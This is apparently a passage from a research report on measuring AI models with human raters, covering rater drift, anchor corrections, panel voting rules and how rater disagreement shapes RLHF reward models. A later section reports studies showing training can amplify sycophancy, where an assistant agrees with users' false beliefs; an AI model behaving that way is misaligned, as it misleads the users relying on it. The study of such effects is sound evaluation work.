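People's choices between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes for a winner showed no trend (margin of error about ±2 points over the period), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in 2023, but the data from those months are sparse. Rising standards therefore put a newer version at a disadvantage mainly when a developer compares absolute scores from different dates.

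Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, whom they could identify only by network address, and found an increase of 1.90 points a month among those they observed for at least a month. A change in who uses the site therefore does not account for the whole rise. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote. Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so the change seems to come from longer experience rather than a brief contrast.

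Harder prompts are a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for language, subject and measured difficulty barely reduced the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. But the data contained no text, and voters wrote their own prompts, so even someone who judged the same two models twice was usually reading answers to different questions. The average quality of models on the site also rose almost exactly in step with time, so the analysis cannot show that better models caused the harsher verdicts.

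There is strong evidence that verdicts became harsher, and good but less direct evidence that people's standards rose. Paid raters with a detailed rubric may change less than volunteers who simply decide whether an answer is good enough.

Shifts in scoring between rounds could greatly affect measurements of progress. A model from the August 2024 comparisons would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78 per cent of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 per cent in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, so anyone who tracked only that share would have seen no improvement.

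### Correcting a score with anchor responses

Anchor responses are a fixed set of old answers that raters score again in every round. Suppose version A averages 7.2 out of 10 in round one and version B averages 7.5 in round two, so B seems to be 0.3 better. The panel also scores the same 40 anchors in both rounds, and their average rises from 7.2 to 7.7. The anchors have not changed, so the raters' standard seems to have loosened by 0.5. The corrected difference is

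(7.5 − 7.2) − (7.7 − 7.2) = −0.2

and B is now 0.2 below A.

This correction has its own error, which the developer can estimate from the change in each anchor's score between the rounds. If those changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 across 40 anchors, the standard error of their average is 1.5/√40, or 0.24. With 400 anchors, it would be 0.075.

| Anchors | Standard error of the shift | 95% interval for the shift | 95% interval for B minus A |
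|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.96 | −0.66 to 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.075 | 0.35 to 0.65 | −0.35 to −0.05 |

With 40 anchors, the developer can't tell which version is better. With 400 anchors and the same average shift, B is probably worse.

Even that conclusion assumes that the averages for A and B are exact. If each comes from 500 answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, sampling error widens the 400-anchor interval to between −0.49 and 0.09, and the sign is uncertain again. The developer would need about 2,000 answers from each version to bring the whole interval just below zero.

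Correcting for a shift with a small anchor set can make a comparison less accurate. If the true shift is only 0.1, ignoring it produces an error of 0.1, while correcting it with 40 anchors adds a typical error of 0.24. Each rater should score the same share of the anchors as of the new answers. Otherwise the anchors measure the shift for a different mix of raters from the one that scored the new version.

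### Joint scoring, hidden labels and anchors compared

Having the same raters score both versions together cancels the shift and takes fewer scores than using anchors. Suppose the difference between the two versions' scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 2. Scoring both answers to 400 prompts takes 800 scores and gives a standard error of 0.10. The anchor method, with 500 answers from each version and 400 anchors, takes 1,800 scores over the two rounds and gives a standard error of about 0.15.

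Joint scoring requires the developer to have kept the old version or its answers, and some old answers will have become outdated. It also doesn't show whether either version meets a fixed standard. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, small declines can accumulate. Four successive versions that are each 0.1 worse than the last could all pass a test that detects only differences above 0.2, leaving the assistant 0.4 worse. Including a much older version in each round would help catch this gradual decline.

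Hiding which answer comes from which version guards against bias from raters who expect the new one to be better. It does not stop standards from drifting. Arena's voters became harsher even though they did not know which models they were judging. Raters may also recognise a version by its style. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a change of tone in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and a rater who has used both versions could identify the new one by the same change.

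Anchors are most useful when a developer needs to follow an absolute score over time or can no longer run an old version. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 unchanged models. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly changes measured on pairs without the model in question reduced the average rise to 0.19 points, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

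Those reference models were still answering new prompts. Saved answers to saved prompts are a stricter anchor, but raters may remember them. If raters in the worked example remembered two-fifths of the anchors and repeated their old scores, a true shift of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. The corrected difference between A and B would then be zero, hiding B's decline. Raters are less likely to remember anchors if the pool is large and the anchors are hidden among new answers.

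Anchors can also stop resembling current answers. If assistants improve until every anchor gets the lowest score, the anchors can't show any further tightening of the standard. Well before that, raters' standards for obvious mistakes may shift differently from their standards for tone, just as the strict reviewer of job interviews was much harsher on some parts of the rubric than on others. A developer can replace some anchors with recent answers in each round and keep the rest to link it to the previous round, though each new link adds some error.

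*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a judge model's severity can also shift with a new release. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the anchor method to these models. The anchor answers are frozen, so a change in their scores must come from the judge rather than the product. In Li's simulations, a conventional test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs in which nothing had changed. A developer who checks human raters every week would face a milder form of this problem and should use a stricter threshold.

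Removing a shift isn't always right. If users really expect more than they did a year ago, an answer that met their needs then may not meet them now. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores, one on a fixed standard and one on the current standard. The fixed score is the better guide to whether the assistant has changed, and the current score is the better guide to whether people are satisfied with it.

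### Which study designs give rankings that repeat

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of assigning work to raters. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of these ratings.

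Stable ranking probability is the chance that a second study of the same design will rank every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order. If the first study finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the second must also place both A above B and C above D, though the differences don't have to be significant again.

The best way to assign work was to have the same rater score every system's translation of a given document. In the English–German data, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without restrictions. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from each system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though usually less. This balances the effect of raters' severity across systems, but not the effect of differences in how they react to particular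 documents. These results support scoring an assistant's versions together on the same prompts.

With a fixed number of ratings, having one rater score each translation worked better than having two raters score half as many documents. Rescaling each rater's scores to a common average and spread helped most when work was poorly assigned. Equal workloads worked better for English–German, but very unequal workloads worked better for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce differences between raters.

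The advice to use one rating per item may not suit scoring assistants. People judging an assistant's tact or usefulness may disagree more than the expert translators did when looking for errors, which would make second ratings more valuable.

The simulated studies all used the same set of ratings, so they show how rankings vary with the choice of raters and documents, but not how rankings change when people's standards shift. To measure that, a developer could save the answers from one release review and have a panel score them again six months later without seeing the earlier results.

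## How a panel's verdict depends on who sits on it

A developer can get a different verdict by choosing different raters, even if the date, the instructions and the answers stay the same. How much the verdict changes depends on the size of the panel and the rule for combining its members' judgements.

### Five ways to combine judgements

Suppose five raters score the warm reply to the café owner from 1 to 7, where 4 or more counts as acceptable. They give it 1, 2, 6, 6 and 7.

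| Rule | Verdict on the reply | What the verdict hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.4 | Whether the raters were lukewarm or divided |
| Majority | Acceptable | How many objected, and how strongly |
| Unanimity | Not acceptable | Whether one member objected or all five did |
| Adjudication by a senior reviewer | Whatever the reviewer decides | How the others voted |
| Discussion to consensus | Whatever the group agrees on | What each member thought beforehand, and who gave way |

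Another reply with scores of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 would also average 4.4, although nobody objected to it.

Majority voting can hide a large change between versions. Suppose 10 per cent of raters would object to a typical answer from the old version and 40 per cent to one from the new version. A large panel that votes on each answer would pass nearly every answer from both. If the developer instead asked one randomly chosen rater about each answer, it would see the objection rate rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

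### Verdicts on a borderline answer

Suppose 60 per cent of possible raters would call an answer a violation, and a developer picks three of them at random. The probability that at least two say "violation" is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A panel of three reaches a "violation" verdict with probability 0.648, only slightly higher than the 0.6 for a single rater. Two independent panels of three reach the same verdict 54 per cent of the time (0.648² + 0.352²), compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. With five members, the probability of a "violation" verdict is 0.683 and two panels agree 57 per cent of the time. Two panels would need about 63 members each to agree 90 per cent of the time. Borderline answers like this one help explain why removing some raters could flip 18.6 per cent of the harm labels in PluriHarms, by the published count.

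The rule a panel uses can affect its verdict more than who sits on it. The table shows how often a panel of three would call an answer a violation.

| Share of raters who would object | If one objection is enough | By majority | If all three must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

If one objection is enough for a "violation" verdict, two panels agree 88 per cent of the time on the answer that 60 per cent would object to, far more often than under majority voting. This higher agreement doesn't make it a better rule, because it arises from the rule nearly always producing a "violation" verdict for such an answer.

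Majority voting improves accuracy only if most raters are right. If 40 per cent of raters would notice a factual mistake, a panel of three voting by majority catches it 35 per cent of the time, and a panel of five only 32 per cent. If one objection is enough, the panels catch it 78 and 92 per cent of the time. The one-objection rule makes sense for faults a rater can demonstrate, such as a dead link, but on matters of taste it lets whichever member objects most readily decide.

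In a common form of adjudication, two raters judge an answer and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. If the reviewer is a randomly chosen rater, the probability of a "violation" verdict is again 0.648, and the developer needs the third person for only 48 per cent of these answers. But developers usually have the same senior reviewer settle every disagreement. A reviewer who objects to 90 per cent of such answers would bring the violation rate to 79 per cent, and one who objects to 30 per cent would bring it to 50 per cent. Replacing the first reviewer with the second could therefore look like a large improvement in the assistant.

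### Severity in a panel's average

Scoring more answers averages out a panel's chance errors on single answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of how severe its members are. Suppose raters' severity has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The average severity of three randomly chosen raters then has a standard deviation of 0.6/√3, or 0.35 points, however many answers they score. If one panel scores the old version and another scores the new one, the resulting error in the difference between the versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.35 × √2, or 0.49 points. To reduce that to 0.1, the developer would need 72 people on each panel. If the same three people score both versions, this error cancels out.

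The four raters' average scores in the product-design experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.0. Two separate three-person panels of similar raters would typically differ by about 0.85 points, more than twice the effect the researchers were trying to detect.

Standard significance tests miss this error if they treat every rating as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* shows the consequence using safety ratings from 123 people who each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated comparisons between a model that matched the human ratings and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance) was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations, as a real panel would.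 In another dataset, where small groups had each rated a batch of social media comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for one measure from 500 to 2,500.

A larger panel also limits the influence of an unusual member. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers scored how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched experts' reference answers. One volunteer, Participant 3, was the least aligned with the references in 424 of the 620 combinations of model and question (68 per cent), compared with 11 per cent for the next most frequent outlier.

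Removing Participant 3 changed the models' average scores by at most 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change was 0.4 points for one of the two best models, which implies that Participant 3's score for it differed from everyone else's average by about 19 points (0.4 × 47). On a panel of three, the same difference would move the average by about 6 points. Eight of the ten models were within 3 points of one another, so a developer using panels of three could easily get their ranking wrong if Participant 3 scored only one of them.

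Participant 3 was the most frequent outlier, but removing a different participant had a larger effect, moving one model's average by 0.8 points. Participant 3 may not have been an unusual judge. Each volunteer collected their own answers from the models, so some of the differences between their scores may come from differences in the answers.

### More answers or more raters per answer

With a fixed budget, a developer could have one rater compare two versions on each of 1,000 prompts, or ten raters compare them on each of 100. If it wants only the average difference between the versions, it should choose more prompts. For N prompts with K raters each, the variance of the average difference is

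(V₁ + V₂/K) / N

where V₁ is the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt, and V₂ is the variance between raters on the same prompt. If both are 1, the standard error is 0.045 with 1,000 prompts and one rater each, but 0.105 with 100 prompts and ten raters each. The translation ratings that Riley and colleagues analysed point the same way.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, recommend many more raters per item, but for a different kind of test. They simulated tests that compare how closely two models match human ratings, for instance of how offensive a tweet is. One simulated model responded just as people did and the other was slightly distorted. The main measure was the absolute gap between the model's and people's average responses on each item. Even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 responses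 per item to show reliably that the first model was better. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could help.

Adding items can't fully make up for having few raters here, because an absolute gap is never negative. A badly estimated human average makes a model look further from the human standard, and these errors do not cancel across items. When the researchers instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, using more items with fewer responses per item worked better.

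*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to ratings in categories, such as toxic or not toxic. For every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten per item. A developer can rely on so few ratings only if it chooses a suitable measure in advance.

Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. When only the majority label matters, they advise adding items rather than raters. The later simulations suggest that this advice depends on the data. The best design for matching the majority label at the smallest sufficient budget used 40 raters per item for the chatbot conversations and one for the social media comments.

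Research on essay marking shows a more even trade-off between raters and prompts. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), one human rater needed at least four prompts per type of task to reach the target reliability, while two raters needed only two. Both designs use four scores per type of task. An extra prompt takes up a student's time, but an assistant can answer one almost for free, so a developer comparing versions should usually add prompts. The developer needs many raters per answer to learn which answers divide people or what share of users would object.

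A developer can use a large panel without having several people rate each answer. If 50 raters each compare both versions on 20 different prompts, the test covers 1,000 prompts and the result averages over the tastes of 50 people.

### Whether experts agree more than crowd workers

Experts do not seem to agree much more often than ordinary raters do. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one called a tie. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed slightly more often, but their tasks were generally much shorter.

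The experts agreed most when judging weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Their agreement may therefore fall as models improve. Raters in the *Llama 2* evaluation also agreed less when the models were closely matched.

Physicians also disagree when they score medical answers. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians marked whether an answer met a written criterion, such as seeking missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians were split on 22.5 per cent of cases. Because they marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, two physicians marking at random at that rate would differ on 35 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.36. That is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary preference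 data, although they used a weighted kappa.

These comparisons mix differences between people with differences between tasks. The summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and in it researchers agreed with one another about as often as paid raters did. Even if experts agree no more often than other raters, their judgements may be more accurate, since two people without medical training could easily agree that a dangerous dose looks reasonable.

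Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how readily physicians passed answers accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance in single judgements. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in physicians' pass rates, so the pass rates of two separate panels of three would typically differ by 5.4 points, however many answers they marked. Variation specific to individual cases was much larger, at 81.8 per cent of the total, but it mostly averages out over many judgements. With 1,000 judgements per panel, it would add an error of only about 1.7 points to the gap between the panels.

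Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. In a separate process, physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in some of the prompts.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently could agree on how an assistant should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled, but had more trouble agreeing when they didn't know enough about the patient. This suggests that developers should give raters more context. But the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and prompts with missing context may differ from the rest in other ways. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation could be due to individual physicians judging inconsistently.

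### What discussion adds

Discussion can greatly increase agreement, as it did among Stiennon's researchers. But greater agreement does not show that they chose the better summary more often, because people may change their minds after hearing a good argument or just to end the discussion.

Suppose that three raters discuss the answer that 60 per cent of people would object to, and that whoever speaks first is always followed by the other two. Every panel would be unanimous, but its verdict would reflect only one rater's view, so two such panels would agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent if the members had voted independently.

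In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein warn that groups can amplify noise when members follow whoever speaks first or most confidently. They recommend collecting independent judgements before any discussion. A senior employee on a release panel could have a similar influence, particularly over people whose contracts they control. There seems to be little published evidence on how strong these effects are among people who rate assistants.

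An experiment on political discussion supports having people think on their own first. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 people into groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. An AI model scored the quality of the discussions, rewarding things like justifying claims and respecting counterarguments. Discussions after the chatbot sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video, and 0.27 higher than those after written reflection. The improvement is modest, and the questions had no correct answers to check the groups' conclusions against.

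High agreement can also come from rules that measure the wrong thing. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount a study that sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers focused so closely on getting their raters to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, raters scoring an assistant could consistently give wrong scores if their rubric counted every polite phrase as flattery.

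A developer could learn more by having raters vote privately before and after a discussion and record what changed their minds. If three people change their votes after one of them points out that the café's profit forecast is impossible, the discussion has probably corrected an error, but the first votes are better evidence if people switched after the most senior person stated a preference.

### Recording dissent and deciding on a release

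Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. When raters count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is an error to correct. When they decide what counts as sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and the spread of their answers is part of the result. Tasks such as saying what a blurred image shows fall in between, because instructions can define them well but some real ambiguity remains.

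Judging one café reply can involve all of these. Whether the reply mentions the three existing cafés is a question of fact. A good rubric can largely define whether it praises the plan more than the evidence allows, but whether it is too blunt depends on the reader. A single verdict would combine a missed fact with a difference in taste, so the developer could not tell which to fix.

Keeping the votes also lets a developer check later whether dissenters were right, just as it could check testers' views recorded before a launch.

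A developer has to release a version or hold it back even when the panel disagrees. If any objection could block a launch, few versions would get past a large panel. If each of ten testers independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound version, at least one will object to about 65 per cent of sound versions. If the developer has no fixed rule, managers can cite either the majority or the dissenters, depending on whether they want to launch.

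The developer should therefore choose the rule before anyone sees the scores. It could settle questions of taste by majority, but require a measurement before launch whenever a tester names a checkable fault. The overruled testers of GPT-4o had only a vague sense that something was off, so this rule might not have stopped that launch. To catch a case like theirs, the developer would also have to ask uneasy testers for example conversations and have other raters score them without knowing which version produced them.

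## What rater disagreement does to a trained model

Disagreement between raters also affects the model versions themselves, because RLHF trains them on raters' judgements. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one kind of response, the trained assistant can end up giving it almost every time.

### From a split vote to a reply

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the blunt reply to the café owner and 40 per cent prefer the warm one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers the blunt reply depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

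P(blunt preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward for blunt − reward for warm

Solving for the gap gives ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for a 60/40 split. A 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.20, and no finite gap is large enough to match a unanimous panel.

If a dataset records one choice per pair, a vote for the blunt reply looks the same whether raters would split 60/40 or 99/1. Training on that pair alone would widen the gap between the two replies' scores without limit. But if different raters judge thousands of similar pairs and split 60/40, about 40 per cent of the labels will favour the warm reply, and the gap can settle near 0.41. Graded judgements such as "slightly better" would preserve more information, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

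The next step can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which a reply's probability after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the starting model wrote the two replies equally often, a gap of 0.41 would raise the blunt reply's share to 60 per cent with β at 1, 88 per cent with β at 5 and 98 per cent with β at 10. Users would then hardly ever see the reply that two in five raters preferred.

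### How accurate a reward model can be

No reward model can perfectly predict a divided group of raters. Suppose two raters agree on 63 per cent of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers did. If every pair is equally hard, each rater picks the majority's choice with the same probability p, and two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

This gives a p of about 75 per cent. Even a perfect predictor can match a random rater no more often than that, as with one rater's retest agreement.

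The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder to judge than others. At the extreme, suppose raters are unanimous on 26 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 63 per cent of the time (0.26 + 0.74/2), but even a perfect predictor would be right only 63 per cent of the time. With an agreement rate of 63 per cent, the ceiling is therefore between 63 and 75 per cent, and a reward model that scores 63 per cent could be well below the ceiling or at it. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 67 to 74 per cent, so it may have been close to its limit, although they suspected that the sample behind the 63 per cent agreement rate was unrepresentative.

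*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the label noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, at 38.97 per cent. If these errors were random, a model that predicted every true preference correctly would match only about 61 per cent of the labels. Bai and colleagues' model matched a larger share of the labels in their data, so either the estimate is too high or many of the errors are predictable. Predictable errors are worse for training because a reward model can learn them. If raters like flattery, for example, a reward model that favours flattery will predict their choices accurately.

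### Random errors and shared leanings

If 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer but a fifth of all labels are accidentally reversed, that answer's expected share of the labels falls to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The preferred answer still leads, and more data will make its lead clearer. But if raters share a bias, for instance towards length, confidence or flattery, more data cannot correct it, and optimisation can amplify it.

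Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, more common. In their idealised setting, this happens if the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than its correcting replies. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, training has little sycophancy to amplify.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of several ordinary replies. Optimising harder,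 by choosing from more replies, increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

Raters can choose the flattering answer most of the time without producing a reward for flattery, because the reward depends on the average log-odds of their choices. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine of ten pairs, and only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

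Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy, and they prove that it does this while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not tested the correction in training. It also requires detecting agreement reliably, which can be hard when a reply endorses a belief only through its framing.

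### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by adding them deliberately. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model to summarise posts and hold helpful conversations. They treated a larger model's judgements as the true preferences and corrupted a chosen share of them. They trained the small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model.

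When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45 per cent of labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50 per cent. Errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much damage as errors spread evenly.

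Ordinary accuracy checks may miss much of the damage from wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's average reward gap halved when 16 per cent of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33 per cent. With 10 per cent wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

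The Bradley-Terry formula partly predicts the shrinking gap. Reversing a quarter of labels at random roughly halves a small gap without changing which answer leads, and Wu's two figures lie on either side of a quarter. The replies that the reward models chose are stronger evidence of harm. Wu had each model pick the best of up to 64 replies and scored its picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were wrong, the benefit of picking disappeared, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. Those scores also correlated more strongly with length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original model).

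Wu found that errors on close pairs did the most harm. Reversing the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest reward gaps changed the smaller model's preference on 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the clearest 30 per cent were reversed. Gao and colleagues probably saw no such difference because their simulated raters were wrong at most about half the time on close pairs, whereas Wu made every label on such pairs wrong. Real raters are more likely to resemble Gao's, unless they share a bias.

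Asking raters to explain their choices would catch few mistakes. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers and then saw some of the answers they had rejected presented as their choices. They noticed the swap in only 9 per cent of 200 trials. Wu also says that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months, although fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

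In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random label errors harmed a reward model more than systematic shifts in the rating scale. The model, trained on graded feedback, scored 84.3 per cent on the benchmark RewardBench with the original labels, 80.4 per cent with a quarter of them randomised and 75.7 per cent with half randomised. Some randomised labels are right by chance, so randomising a given share of labels introduces fewer errors than reversing the same share. Shifting the scale left the score between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that label errors also matter when answers can be checked, with no safe level of wrong answers in the training data.

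### Averaging, voting and dropping contested answers

Before training a model, developers have to decide how to handle conflicting ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of doing this. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts, with about three people per answer. Raters gave different scores in 85 per cent of cases. The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers.

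| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that rater disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data could explain some of the result, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only about 260 answers with unanimous scores. Averaging and majority voting each leave at most one rating per answer, so the difference between them is better evidence that voting discards something useful.

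Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, and 0.046 higher for those trained on ratings from white rather than Black participants. In all three comparisons, the better-scoring model was trained on the stricter group's ratings. Women had rated the same answers as more toxic than men had, and liberal and white participants had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservative and Black participants had. Stricter ratings may have given the models more faults to correct. The scores reflect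 GPT-4o-mini's own standard, though, so they do not show that one group judges better than another.

Dropping pairs that raters disagree on can remove both errors and useful information. Gao and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence labels helped with certain kinds of noise, while keeping the model closer to its starting point generally did not. But raters are likely to disagree about two good replies that differ mainly in tone, so a reward model trained only on agreed pairs would have few such examples to learn from.

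### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. A 3–2 vote gives the majority's answer a label of 0.6, and training aims for a reward gap of 0.41 instead of treating the vote as unanimous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that majority labels systematically overstate how likely the majority's answer is when annotators really disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread of votes is the right training target because disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in perception.

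A few votes can give a poor estimate of how raters are split. If raters overall split 60/40 on a pair of responses, three of them will still be unanimous 28 per cent of the time, and the soft label will then be as overconfident as a majority label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested training image classifiers on individual votes in turn. This worked better than soft labels when there were only a few votes per image, and equally well when the full spread of votes was available. Keeping every rating, the most successful rule in Ali and colleagues' experiment, also preserves individual judgements.

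### What a single reward leaves out

Even with soft labels, a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ in ways not recorded in the model's input, these scores rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, assuming the data include all comparisons equally often.

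This can differ from majority rule. Suppose three of five raters rank a warm reply first, a mixed one second and a blunt one last. The other two rank the mixed reply first, the blunt one second and the warm one last.

| Reply | Preferred to warm | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

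The reward model ranks the mixed reply first, although three of the five raters prefer the warm one. The mixed reply may be a sensible compromise, but it ranks first only because the data include the blunt reply. The developer's choice of which replies to compare can therefore change what the assistant learns to say. Other voting rules are possible, but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that they often need more information from raters than a single choice.

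Borda count also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. If omitting it benefits 80 per cent of users by 1 unit and harms the other 20 per cent by 10 units, the average user loses 1.2 units. Yet the reward model scores the omission higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

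They propose that the reward model predict a distribution of possible scores for each answer. A developer can then choose cautiously, for example by rejecting an answer that some raters would love and others would consider harmful. They tested this on Anthropic's data, which combine judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The cautious rule greatly reduced how often the model preferred responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict sharply in those cases, and subtler disagreement may be harder to detect, as Zhang and colleagues' weak results with predicted spreads suggest.

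### Weighting raters by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give more weight to raters who seem reliable. Their method, RGPO, assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. It estimates these preferences and the raters' accuracy together:

1. For each rater, it estimates how often they vote for the first answer, the second answer or a tie under each possible true preference.
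2. It uses these rates to calculate the probability of each true preference for every pair.
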